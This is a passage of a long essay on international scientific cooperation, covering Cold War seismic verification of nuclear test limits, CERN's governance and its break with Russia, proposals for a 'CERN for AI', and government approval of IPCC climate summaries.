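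The trouble lay in the conversion from magnitude to yield. American formulas rested mainly on explosions in Nevada, where hot rock in the upper mantle absorbs much of a P-wave's energy. The rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, absorbs much less, so the same bomb produces a larger signal there. Richards and Zavales give published formulas for both places:

- Nevada: m = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
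- Balapan, part of the Semipalatinsk site: m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

Suppose a Soviet test at Balapan registers magnitude 6.0. The Nevada formula gives log Y = (6.0 − 3.92) / 0.81 = 2.57, or about 370 kilotons, far above the limit. The Balapan formula gives log Y = (6.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = 2.07, or about 117 kilotons, well within it.

US officials adjusted the Nevada formula and kept their own constants secret. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, report that in 1977 the Air Force's scientific review panel unanimously agreed that a correction was needed. However, it recommended only about half the correction that the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. In the example, the full correction is about 0.4 of a magnitude unit. Subtracting half of it leaves magnitude 5.8, which the Nevada formula converts to roughly 210 kilotons, so a legal test would still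 have looked like a violation.

From 1981 until 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. Van der Vink and Paine blame these accusations on the inadequate correction. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for a complete test ban, but a 1988 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found no technical basis for the charge. Even with the best correction, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed the limit, but no more than would be expected from random error.

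The US government had known about the problem for years. In 1965 the Nevada formula had put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. Under the 1974 treaty, each side was also to give the other the yields of two tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have allowed a direct correction. But this depended on ratification, which the United States put off, and the two sides did not exchange the yields until June 1988.

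### American instruments in Kazakhstan

In August 1985 the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, suspended nuclear testing and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused. That October the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, told the American physicist Frank von Hippel that Moscow would let foreigners place seismometers around its main test site. In May 1986 the Academy and the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), a New York environmental group, signed an agreement to do this.

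The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks from foundations and other private donors. University seismologists supplied the expertise and lent much of the first equipment. By the end of August, American and Soviet teams had set up three stations about 200 kilometres from the test site. In *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Thomas Cochran, who negotiated the agreement, called the project the largest privately funded scientific exchange ever between the two countries.

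The project was private only on the American side. *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site*, a newspaper article of July 1986, reported that Velikhov described it as non-governmental. But on 9 July, the day the first station opened, the Communist Party's Central Committee formally approved it in *CPSU CC Resolution P20/42* (1986). The committee put Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team and told the propaganda department to arrange an interview in *Pravda* and television coverage. One of the American scientists told the *Los Angeles Times*, in *Seismology Experts*, that he suspected the Soviets had more than scientific motives. He also distanced himself from any political leanings of the NRDC, but thought the measurements were worth making.

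Both governments then restricted the work. When the Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987, it required the stations to shut down around each of its tests. A military official flew in to seal the instruments, and because of delays in restarting them, the stations were off about half the time. In the United States, the Reagan administration limited visiting Soviet seismologists to seven days unless they first attended a nuclear test and a demonstration of the government's preferred measuring method. The Soviet side would not let them attend the demonstration, so they had to help choose the Nevada sites from California, using maps, slides and rock samples.

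Shutting down the stations kept the Americans from recording Soviet tests at close range, but the project was still useful. A P-wave from Nevada to Kazakhstan crosses the same rock as one going the other way. By recording Nevada tests at the Kazakh stations, the scientists could estimate how much the rock under each site weakened the signal, and so improve the correction. Cochran said early results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

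The political effect came sooner. In *An appreciation*, von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues (2025) recall strong opposition in the Politburo and say that the project revived support for a test ban in Congress. In August 1986 Representative Edward Markey displayed the first recording from Kazakhstan on the House floor, and the House voted to halt American tests above one kiloton for a year, provided that the Soviet Union continued its own moratorium. Von Hippel and Cochran took part in the project, so they may overstate its importance. American testing continued despite the vote, but the stations made it harder to argue that Moscow would never allow monitoring on its territory.

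### The Joint Verification Experiment

The two governments also arranged their own experiment. In 1987 they brought specialists from their nuclear weapons laboratories to Geneva to resolve the dispute over how to verify the 150-kiloton limit. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* describes the two tests that resulted. The United States exploded a device in Nevada in August 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one at Semipalatinsk in September. Scientists from both countries measured each yield on site.

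The United States wanted to use a method called CORRTEX, in which technicians lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the near end, and the speed at which the cable shortens indicates the bomb's yield. CORRTEX works only if the testing country cooperates in advance, so it cannot detect a secret test.

In Nevada, CORRTEX gave readings of 155 to 163 kilotons for an American explosion, apparently above the 150-kiloton limit. US officials said the true yield was below the limit, and the Soviet news agency noted that distant Soviet seismometers had put it at 140. The CORRTEX readings were within the method's stated error of 30%, so they did not establish a violation, but Washington's preferred method had proved able to raise the same false alarm as seismology. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic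 Yield Determinations*, combined two seismic measurements of the Soviet explosion and got 113 kilotons.

The experiment helped the two countries agree on new verification rules, and the US Senate approved the 1974 treaty in September 1990. Several participants valued the personal contact more than the measurements. But the governments had chosen the scientists and the question, and they controlled the data. The United States refused to publish the Soviet yield data from the experiment, although Moscow had reportedly agreed to their release.

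The choice of question may also have served a political purpose. Shortly after leaving the Pentagon in 1988, a senior arms-control official wrote that some people in the government saw CORRTEX's limitations as an advantage. The more time negotiators spent on a method that could not police a complete ban, the easier it would be to put off such a ban. The experiment could therefore suit opponents of a ban even if its measurements were accurate.

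### How far the evidence constrained governments

By 1990 shared data had made some official claims hard to defend. In 1989 a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. Outsiders could compare four of these yields with recordings from Norway, and all four agreed to within 30%. In February 1990 the US government's annual report on Soviet compliance dropped the word "likely" and said only that "past evidence suggested" breaches.

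This came 13 years after the review panel admitted that the formula needed correcting. In the meantime, officials dismissed the Office of Technology Assessment's study as flawed, and when a congressional committee asked for technical evidence, they supplied none. Van der Vink and Paine see a conflict of interest, because the agencies that judged whether a test ban was verifiable also opposed further limits on testing. Open methods let outsiders expose a weak argument, but only if they had data, expertise and independence from those agencies. University seismologists, Congress's own analysts and the Norwegians had enough of all three.

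### A working system without a treaty in force

The United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996 by 158 votes to three. The treaty bans all nuclear explosions, but it can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Von Hippel and colleagues write that 178 countries had ratified it by February 2025, but the United States and eight others of the 44 had not. In December 2025, the European Leadership Network's *Tried and tested* (2025) still argued for preserving the treaty.

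The monitoring system operates anyway. By November 2021, 303 of its 337 planned facilities had been certified, according to Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*. It uses seismometers, underwater microphones, detectors of very low-frequency sound in the air, and detectors of radioactive material. It detected all six North Korean tests between 2006 and 2017. The only other countries to have tested nuclear weapons since 1996 are India and Pakistan, both in 1998.

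Under the treaty, the secretariat in Vienna collects and analyses the data, but only member states may decide whether a suspicious event was a violation. This gives the secretariat's scientists some protection from pressure over verdicts, but they cannot contradict a government that interprets the data to suit itself. Other governments can do so if they have their own seismologists. The research institute NORSAR, for example, advises the Norwegian foreign ministry on such events and gives it details that the secretariat has no mandate to provide.

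## CERN and the proposals for a similar AI laboratory

The seismologists shared a method of detection, while their governments kept control of the bombs and most of the instruments. At the CERN physics laboratory, states own the equipment together. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and it now has 25 members. People who cite CERN as a model for AI disagree about which parts to copy.

### The rules of 1953

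CERN's founding treaty, which the UK Foreign Office published as *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960), bars it from any concern with "work for military requirements" and requires it to make its results generally available. The two rules reinforce each other, because a government would gain little by bringing a weapons project into a laboratory that has to publish. A member government can still withhold information if it thinks sharing it would harm its security.

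Every three years, the CERN Council sets a scale of contributions based on each member state's average national income. At first, no state had to pay more than 25% of the cost of the basic programme. CERN's amended *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971) replaced this fixed limit with one that the Council can set for each programme. Each state has one vote in the Council, however much it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, but appointing a director-general needs the votes of two-thirds of all member states, and admitting a new member needs the votes of all of them.

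Each state sends two delegates to the Council. According to CERN's *Our Governance*, one represents the government's administration and the other national scientific interests. They share a single vote, so the scientific delegate can disagree with the government's but cannot vote separately. Scientists have more freedom on the Scientific Policy Committee, which judges the merit of proposed research. Its members elect new members for their scientific eminence, regardless of nationality, and the Council appoints them. CERN's staff may not take instructions from any government, and the member states have promised not to try to influence them.

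Large contributors have more power than the voting rules suggest, because any state can leave after giving notice. When CERN was building the Large Hadron Collider, Germany threatened to leave unless it got the budget cuts it wanted, according to Scientific American's *Who Will Build the Next Giant Particle Collider?* Germany is now the largest contributor, so if it carried out a similar threat today, the other members would face a large bill.

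### Working with Soviet institutes

Soviet officials distrusted CERN. The American physicist Isidor Rabi had promoted a joint European laboratory at a UNESCO meeting in 1950, and communist newspapers in France attacked CERN as an American scheme. In November 1955 Boris Vannikov, a deputy minister in the Soviet ministry responsible for atomic weapons, argued against joining. He warned that paying for materials and facilities would not guarantee the communist countries access in case of "possible complications". *Competing for Collaboration on Particle Accelerators in the Multipolar Cold War World* (Hof, Panoutsopoulos and Silva Neto, 2025) describes how Moscow instead founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR) at Dubna, north of Moscow, with ten other socialist states in March 1956. The ministry had already proposed that the two laboratories exchange data and staff.

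According to CERN's archive, its member states approved such exchanges in December 1959, provided they were reciprocal. The following summer, three physicists from Dubna arrived in Geneva for six months.

A much larger project followed at Serpukhov, south of Moscow, where the Soviet Union was building the world's most powerful accelerator. In 1967 it accelerated particles to an energy of 76 billion electronvolts, while CERN's best machine reached 28 billion. Western physicists wanted to use the Soviet accelerator, and Soviet physicists wanted CERN's instruments. Under an agreement of 4 July 1967 (CERN Courier), CERN supplied equipment for extracting the beam and sorting its particles. Mixed teams built and tested the equipment, partly because the Soviet specialists could learn to run it only by working beside its designers.

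Western governments restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, so CERN had to clear its equipment for shipment. Twenty-two of the components came from six countries. Hof and colleagues found that the European governments agreed and that Switzerland, as host, interpreted its own rules generously. The United States, which was not a CERN member, blocked a laser and some similar items, and the Serpukhov staff had to find replacements. So even in a field with no direct military use, a government outside the organisation could withhold equipment from an experiment because it was made in that government's country.

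CERN packed the equipment in June 1968. Two months later Soviet and allied troops invaded Czechoslovakia, but the joint teams completed their first experiments by the end of the year. Physics Today's *CERN-Serpukhov Collaboration Yields Data on Particle Yields* (1969) noted that this was the first time Western and Soviet scientists had worked on the same instrument with both groups supplying apparatus.

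The Convention probably made this cooperation easier for CERN's members to approve, because they did not have to ask whether the results would be secret or which country's military would use them. But the Soviet side also had something to trade. Once CERN was building a more powerful accelerator, its managers asked Soviet teams to contribute money or equipment in return for access. They also delayed renewing the agreement while they waited for the outcome of the East-West security conference in Helsinki. They signed the new terms in July 1975, just before the conference's closing summit.

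### Russia's exclusion after 2022

On 8 March 2022, twelve days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council suspended Russia's observer status. Its resolution, *CERN Response to the Aggression against Ukraine* (2022), cites the clause against military work. Later that month the Council also stopped joint events with JINR and barred CERN's scientists from JINR's committees. In June it said it intended to let its agreements with Russia and Belarus lapse in 2024.

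Meanwhile, the physicists could not agree on how to sign their papers. A paper from a big collider experiment lists thousands of authors with their institutes, and some researchers refused to be listed beside colleagues from Russian institutes. Researchers estimated that dozens of papers from ATLAS, one of the largest experiments, were held up, according to Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship*. The Japanese experiment, Belle II, solved the problem by leaving out everyone's institute. Poland's science ministry then objected that this broke its funding rules, which also disrupted the discussions at CERN, Research Professional News reported.

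In 2023, the CERN experiments agreed on a compromise, described in *Science4Peace in difficult times* (Van Mechelen, 2023). Russian and Belarusian authors kept their names on the papers, but the experiments replaced the name of each author's institute with a statement that it had a cooperation agreement with CERN. Journals received the full list, including the institutes, but readers could not see it. The experiments also stopped acknowledging Russian funders in the papers. The dispute changed the public record of who had paid for the measurements and where the authors worked, but not the measurements themselves.

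The Council made its final decision in December 2023, and cooperation ended with Belarus on 27 June 2024 and with Russia on 30 November 2024. CERN does not publish its votes, but Meduza's *Concerning CERN* (2024), a version of an investigation by the Russian science outlet T-invariant, cites a report that Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained.

Estimates of how many people this affected depend on the date and on whether they include scientists from JINR in Dubna. *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (Physics Today, 2024) reports that about 1,000 scientists from Russian institutes, including several hundred from JINR, worked with CERN before the invasion. By the autumn of 2024, a CERN spokesman put the number who would have to stop at fewer than 500 (*500 scientists to be impacted if Europe lab cuts Russia ties*, Dawn). About 90 found posts in Europe or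 the United States and could stay. Roughly 100 doctoral students had to leave but kept access to the data for a year to finish their theses. The rule applied to scientists' employers rather than their nationality, so a Russian physicist with a job in Italy could continue.

CERN and its partners also had to replace Russian contributions of 2.3 million Swiss francs a year for running the experiments and 50 million francs' worth of equipment for upgrades. These sums are small for an organisation of CERN's size. Germany's departure would have cost far more, and an organisation may find it easier to oppose a partner whose money it does not need.

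### Why Dubna stayed

JINR has its own agreement with CERN because it is formally an international organisation, with 16 member countries. In June 2024 the CERN Council voted on whether to end that agreement too. According to T-invariant, 13 of CERN's 23 member states were in favour, but the motion needed two-thirds, or 16. Existing work could therefore continue, but the restrictions of March 2022 stayed in force, so JINR cannot start new projects with CERN or send people who were not already involved.

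The exception has become less useful than its defenders hoped. The Insider quoted an unnamed source at CERN who said that some Russian physicists had hoped to keep their access by taking jobs at Dubna, until CERN refused to accept new names. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who runs the Kurchatov Institute and is close to Vladimir Putin, also closed this route from the Russian side by forbidding employees under his control to take a second affiliation at JINR. He welcomed the "possible complications" that Vannikov had mentioned almost seventy years earlier, calling the return of Russian specialists from Geneva a "gift".

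### The argument over exclusion

Supporters of the break point out that Russian scientific institutes publicly backed the war. Tetiana Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist on ATLAS, told Physics Today that the question was whether to work with institutes that also do military projects. She counted at least 78 sanctioned Russian institutes among JINR's partners, and noted that Russia supplies nearly 80% of JINR's budget and 93% of its employees. Borys Grynyov, Ukraine's representative to the Council, called Dubna a back door for spies.

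The spying argument seems weaker than the institutional one. CERN publishes its physics, so a spy would be after electronics, computing or personal contacts, and would have to find something that a buyer could not get elsewhere. Hryn'ova's objection to cooperating with institutes that help to build weapons applies even if nobody steals anything, because cooperation brings prestige, training and foreign partners to employers that support the war.

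Opponents answer that the ban hurts the wrong people. Hundreds of Russian physicists who worked with CERN had signed a letter against the invasion, some at real risk. Van Mechelen spoke for the Science4Peace Forum, a group scientists formed in March 2022 to defend cooperation in peaceful basic research. He warned that colleagues who opposed the war could feel abandoned. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist in Hamburg who grew up in Dubna, expects young Russians to turn to China or use their skills for the military.

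Critics point out that CERN kept working at Serpukhov after Soviet tanks entered Prague in 1968, and ask why it can't keep working with Russia now. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with Moscow for the US National Science Foundation and others, replies that, unlike the Cold War, this is "a hot war". Czechoslovakia also had no formal tie to CERN in 1968, whereas Ukraine was an associate member, so the Council was responding to an attack on part of its own organisation.

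Neither side has shown that exclusion or contact changes what the Russian government does. The episode is more informative about CERN, whose rules protect it well against one dominant member but hardly at all against a view that most members share. No single government could have expelled Russia, and a determined minority preserved the link with Dubna. But governments made the decision, and the scientists who objected could only lobby them.

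Russia's legal position mattered as well. At CERN it was an outside partner whose agreement the members could let expire. In ITER, the fusion reactor that Europe is building in France with six partners, Russia is a full member and supplies parts of the machine. Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) reported that Russia was still in ITER in September 2026 and that Brussels faced a dilemma over its reliance on Russian technology.

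### A billion dollars from private donors

CERN wants to build a new collider in a 91-kilometre tunnel, at a cost of about 15 billion Swiss francs ($19 billion). In December 2025 donors pledged €860 million (about $1 billion) towards it. They were the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund set up by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel. CERN said this was the first time private donors had agreed to support one of its flagship projects. Schmidt had already given $48 million for AI tools to analyse collider data, according to Li (2024).

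The Convention permits gifts if their conditions are consistent with CERN's purposes. According to a *Nature* interview excerpted in Briefly's *What a $1-billion pledge means for CERN's ambitious supercollider plans*, the pledges come with no strings attached and the Council reviews the agreements. There is no sign that the donors want a say in how physicists interpret collisions.

The donors could more plausibly influence which machine is built. The 4gravitons blog post *For Newtonmas, One Seventeenth of a New Collider* (2025) treats the money as a nudge to governments and raises the question of whether it made CERN bolder. The physicists' own strategy process had already recommended this collider when CERN announced the pledges, so the donors were backing a project that was already the favourite. Still, the money is for this project alone, and a government that prefers a cheaper one would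 now have to explain why it is turning down a billion dollars.

The pressure on the Council may grow. Swissinfo's *Can CERN's $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* reports that members are expected to cover half of the cost. Even if the EU adds the €3 billion that the director-general, Mark Thomson, hopes for, CERN would be about 4 billion francs short. It is seeking more donors and money from non-member states. The Council can still say no after one gift that covers about 5% of the cost, but several such gifts tied to the same machine would make that harder. It expects to decide around 2028.

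### Three plans called "CERN for AI"

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed a CERN for AI in 2017, and people have since used the phrase for plans with little in common. Some want a European research facility, others want a joint laboratory for safety research, and a few want one international organisation to build the world's most advanced AI systems.

The European plan is mostly meant to help Europe catch up in AI. In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, published a detailed design, *Building CERN for AI*, in 2025. The proposed laboratory would do its own research on trustworthy general-purpose AI and admit like-minded countries from outside the EU. LAION, a German non-profit, had petitioned in 2023 for a public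 facility with 100,000 AI chips that would produce models anyone could inspect and use.

The EU has mostly funded computing centres rather than a joint laboratory. In February 2025 the Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, and compared the scheme to a CERN for AI. But private investors are to share the cost, and companies will be among the main users. The scheme has no common research programme like the one CERN's Council approves, and no general duty to publish. By the end of 2025 the EU and its member states had also backed 19 smaller "AI factories" around public supercomputers. The closest thing to a joint research institute was RAISE, a network for the use of AI in science, which began as a pilot with €107 million, an eighth of what four donors pledged for CERN's collider. The Commission presents these schemes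 as a way for Europe to compete, and none of them was meant to bring rivals together.

A safety laboratory would be closer to the subject of AI control. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho, Joslyn Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies, including an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and ITER. It would give leading researchers large amounts of computing power and access to companies' most advanced models. The paper warns that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies whose systems most need their attention, and that companies might refuse access for security or commercial reasons. Several of the paper's contributors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they were familiar with the kind of company that would be asked for access.

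Their other technical body, the "Frontier AI Collaborative", would be a partnership of governments and companies that develops or acquires powerful AI and shares it with countries that lack it. *Multinational AGI Consortium*, by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposed a far more drastic arrangement in the same year, in which a single secure organisation would develop advanced AI for its member countries and governments would ban everyone else from doing so. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a system that can match people at most intellectual work. The consortium's appeal is that it would end the race, since no company or state would have a competitor to beat. In February 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a milder version, a "CERN for AGI" to do frontier research jointly, with a separate body to monitor unsafe projects.

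Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought think CERN is the wrong precedent for a joint AI developer. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they propose instead the consortium that built the first global system of communications satellites. Intelsat sold a commercially valuable service, and its members' votes depended on how much they invested, which at first gave the United States a majority. MacAskill's 2026 outline of an international project also put the United States in the lead, with allied countries as founders. Washington might be more willing to accept a project like this, but it would not include rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competing system.

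### Do CERN's conditions hold for AI?

CERN's members could share everything they found because a new particle had no obvious use to an army or a company. A capable AI model is useful to both as soon as it works, so each member of a joint developer would worry about what the others did with it. This is a serious objection, and the American veto on a laser for Serpukhov suggests that a worried government may block the sharing of technology. Hausenloy and colleagues would answer that this danger is the reason to put development under common control. That is a reason to want the laboratory, but it doesn't show that governments would agree to it. Supporters of a safety laboratory have a better reply, because they can leave out work on making models more capable. But safety and capability work overlap, since better control also makes a model more useful to armies and companies.

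Cost gave CERN's members another reason to stay together. No European country wanted to pay for a world-class accelerator alone, and the next one is so expensive that it needs donors as well. Swissinfo reports that China has put off a decision on its own giant collider until 2030 and has shown interest in joining CERN's. AI also looks expensive, but private companies are already paying for it. Microsoft alone planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in its 2025 financial year, more than four times the estimated cost of CERN's new collider. Proponents reply, correctly, that most governments and nearly all universities cannot spend that much. This gives Europe, Canada or Brazil a reason to share the cost, but it is a much weaker reason for the United States and China, the two countries whose participation would matter most, because each has companies that can build frontier models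 without foreign help.

Safety research might need less money. A laboratory could study models that companies had already trained, or open models that anyone can download, for a fraction of the cost of training new ones. But it would then depend on the owners for access to the most advanced models, whereas CERN does not rely on outside owners for the protons it studies.

Of CERN's rules, open publication is the least suited to an AI laboratory. Outsiders can check CERN's results because they are public, and a member state has no reason to suspect that another is getting a better version. In AI, a paper on how to defeat a model's safeguards may help attackers before anyone can repair them, and a trained model is a file that a thief can copy. Yoshua Bengio's *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023) proposed a network of publicly funded, non-profit laboratories in several countries that would work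 on defences against dangerous AI and keep some results confidential. With several laboratories, no single government or director could take control of all the work. The proposal makes sense, but someone would have to decide who could read the confidential results, a problem that CERN avoided. If a joint laboratory withheld a result from the public and showed it to its member governments, those governments would gain an advantage from membership, and everyone outside would have grounds for suspicion.

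An AI laboratory could also take too long to set up. CERN's main accelerator began work about seven years after the founders agreed on the treaty, and it was not out of date when it did. If governments had agreed on an AI laboratory in 2019 and kept to that schedule, it would have opened in 2026 with a plan made when language models struggled to write a coherent page. Supporters can reply that a laboratory could start within months by renting computing power instead of building a machine. But the treaty may be the slow part, because states would have to settle the votes, the contributions, the host country and the rules on secrecy before any of them trusted the others with a powerful model.

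Members of a joint AI laboratory would also have to decide what happens when one of them leaves. A state that withdraws from CERN loses the use of a machine that stays near Geneva, so the other members can carry on much as before. A state that withdrew from an AI laboratory might take a copy of the model and staff who knew how to build the next one. Strict security could make copying difficult, but it would have to operate on some country's territory, and the other members would need to trust that host more than CERN's members have ever had to trust Switzerland.

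## The IPCC and government approval of climate science

Governments have much more power over the science at the IPCC, which assesses climate research, than at CERN. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports, but its 195 member countries must approve, line by line, the summaries that ministers and journalists read. CERN's member governments decide what the laboratory builds and whom it works with, but they have no say in how its measurements are interpreted.

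### Why governments wanted control

In October 1985, scientists from 29 countries attended a UN-sponsored meeting in Villach, Austria, in a personal capacity. They concluded that the world could warm more in the first half of the 21st century than ever before in human history, and urged governments to consider a treaty.

Officials in Washington disagreed about how to respond. Some in the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency wanted to prepare for a treaty, while the Energy Department distrusted conclusions from scientists no government had chosen. An official assessment suited both camps because it let the government take the subject seriously and put off any commitment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC* says the Reagan administration was also wary of UN control and feared that independent scientists would make more strong statements like the June 1988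 Toronto conference's call for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005. The Toronto conference may have increased this fear, but governments had already asked for an intergovernmental body in 1987.

Two UN bodies, the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme, created the IPCC in 1988. *Origin and Design*, a scholarly chapter on its founding, notes that the panel's intergovernmental status let policymakers directly influence its work. *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process* (Agrawala, 1997) describes the panel as keeping a difficult balance between sound science and political acceptability.

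The Reagan administration may have hoped for a quieter body than the IPCC became. In its first report, in 1990, the IPCC said it was certain that human emissions were adding to the greenhouse effect, and governments signed a climate treaty two years later. Michael Oppenheimer, who then ran the atmosphere programme at the Environmental Defense Fund, later attributed the IPCC's existence partly to a miscalculation by the administration.

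### From outline to approved summary

Each full assessment has three main volumes, on climate science, on impacts and adaptation, and on ways of cutting emissions. Work on each volume begins with an outline. For the seventh assessment, now in progress, experts met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 to develop the outlines, and governments agreed on them two months later, according to the American Geophysical Union. A government that dislikes a subject can try to keep it out of the outline, when there are not yet any authors who could defend it.

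Governments and accredited observer organisations, including some universities, then nominate authors. The IPCC's Bureau makes the selection, as AGU's *New US Academic Alliance for the IPCC opens critical nomination access* (2025) explains. Governments elect the Bureau's 34 members, who are climate experts from all regions, for the length of the assessment. A government can therefore influence the choice of authors, but it can't appoint them directly.

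Outside experts review the authors' first draft, experts and governments review the second, and governments alone review the final draft of the summary. Any qualified person may register as an expert reviewer. Review editors check that the authors have dealt with the comments. The IPCC later publishes the comments with the expert reviewers' names.

Next, delegates and leading authors meet, usually for about a week, and work through the summary line by line on a screen until nobody objects. When they get stuck, a smaller group leaves the room to look for a compromise. Delegates accept the chapters as a whole, without editing them. Acceptance means that they regard the text as a comprehensive, objective and balanced account. Authors may later adjust a chapter to make it consistent with the summary.

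Governments can remove a true statement much more easily than they can insert a false one, because authors can refuse any sentence that the chapters do not support but cannot make delegates keep a supported one. In Brussels in April 2007, for example, Chinese and Saudi delegates objected to the "very high confidence" that authors had expressed in a finding that climate change was already affecting many natural systems. The authors refused to lower the rating, and one of them walked out. The compromise kept the finding without a confidence level.

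The IPCC's rules require members to use their best efforts to reach consensus, but they allow a report to record differing scientific views instead of deleting the disputed text. In practice, chairs usually keep looking for wording that everyone will tolerate.

### Ben Santer's chapter, 1995

Ben Santer, a climate modeller at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, led the chapter of the IPCC's second assessment on whether people were already changing the climate. The chapter's strongest evidence came from comparing predicted patterns of warming with observed ones. Greenhouse gases and industrial haze should warm some regions and layers of the atmosphere more than others, and natural variation is unlikely to produce the same pattern by chance. A match is therefore better evidence about causes than a rise in the average temperature.

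When delegates met in Madrid in November 1995 to approve the summary, the oil exporters Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted the draft's finding of an "appreciable" human influence on climate. After long argument, the delegates agreed to "discernible", which the IPCC chair, Bert Bolin, had suggested. The new word was weaker but arguably more accurate, since the pattern studies were better at detecting an influence than at measuring its size.

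Santer then revised his chapter in response to comments from reviewers and the Madrid meeting, and removed a closing summary that the other chapters did not have. In 1996 the Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal, car and other companies, accused the IPCC of "scientific cleansing". The physicist Frederick Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that he had never seen "a more disturbing corruption of the peer-review process". Critics pointed to deleted passages, including a statement that no study had clearly attributed the observed changes to greenhouse gases.

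Santer and about forty colleagues replied that the rules required authors to respond to comments, and that the published chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length. *Self-Governance and Peer Review in Science-for-Policy* (2001), by the historian Paul Edwards and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider, found that Santer had followed the rules, but that the rules were vague about changes made so late in the process. Schneider was an IPCC author, so he was not a neutral judge. The IPCC introduced review editors when it revised its procedures in 1999.

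The oil exporters got a milder adjective. The industry campaign did not change the text, though it damaged Santer's reputation and took up much of his time. Government approval probably helped the finding survive, because an attack on one chapter author could not easily undo a sentence that governments' own delegates had debated word by word. In July 1996, a month after Seitz's article, most of the ministers at the UN climate talks in Geneva endorsed the report.

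### The replacement of Robert Watson, 2002

In February 2001, about two weeks after George W. Bush became president, an ExxonMobil lobbyist sent the White House a memo about the IPCC's chair, the atmospheric chemist Robert Watson. The memo included the question "Can Watson be replaced now at the request of the U.S.?" The Natural Resources Defense Council obtained the memo under freedom-of-information law and published it in April 2002.

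That month Watson stood for a second term. The United States supported Rajendra Pachauri, an Indian engineer and economist, who won by 76 votes to 49. The memo shows that ExxonMobil's lobbyist had raised the idea of replacing Watson, and the evidence fits well with the company using the US government to pursue it. It is less certain that this decided the election. The United States had one vote in a secret ballot, and many developing countries had their own reason to prefer Pachauri, since nobody from a developing country had ever chaired the panel.

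If the plan was meant to produce milder findings, it failed. Al Gore, the former vice-president, had called Pachauri the "let's drag our feet" candidate, but Pachauri soon became an outspoken supporter of emission cuts. The next assessment, in 2007, concluded that people had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, up from "likely" in the previous one. An IPCC chair runs meetings and speaks to the press, but hundreds of other people write the chapters.

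### The missing charts of 2014

Delegates met in Berlin in April 2014 to consider the fifth assessment's volume on cutting emissions. The draft summary contained charts that sorted countries into four income groups and showed that upper-middle-income countries, such as China, accounted for most of the recent growth in emissions.

The charts grouped countries by income, while the 1992 climate treaty divides them into a fixed list of industrialised countries with heavier duties and everyone else. Governments were negotiating what became the Paris Agreement at the time. Nobody had shown the numbers to be wrong, but several developing countries rejected the charts because they saw the income groups as a way to bring in a new division of responsibility. Some wealthier countries would not accept a summary that broke the figures down in other ways, so the delegates removed the country groups altogether.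 The full report and its longer technical summary kept them.

Some authors were dismayed. *Getting Serious About Categorizing Countries* (2014), by David Victor and colleagues, argued that useful analysis needs such groups. *Political Implications of Data Presentation*, a reply by Navroz Dubash, Marc Fleurbaey and Sivan Kartha in the same issue of *Science*, argued that no way of grouping countries is politically neutral. They had a point, since a chart of all emissions since the industrial revolution would have drawn attention to Europe and the United States instead. But this is a reason to print both charts rather than omit both, as the delegates did.

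The economist Robert Stavins, who led the chapter on international cooperation, reported an even larger loss. In *Is the IPCC Government Approval Process Broken?* (2014), he wrote that delegates in Berlin had cut almost 75% of his section of the summary because they could agree only on text that made no government uncomfortable. He did not object to the treatment of the chapter itself, which stayed intact, but few ministers have time to read a thousand pages.

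### Whether approval weakens the findings

Famous disputes are a biased sample, because delegates' improvements to the text attract little coverage. Katharine Mach and colleagues therefore compared drafts of IPCC summaries with the approved versions in *A Multistage Crucible of Revision and Approval Shapes IPCC Policymaker Summaries* (2016). They found that government review and approval generally made the text longer, often by adding explanation, which suggests that delegates do not simply cut whatever they dislike. However, Mach and some of her colleagues had helped to run the fifth assessment, and a count of added words cannot show whether the most important sentence was removed.

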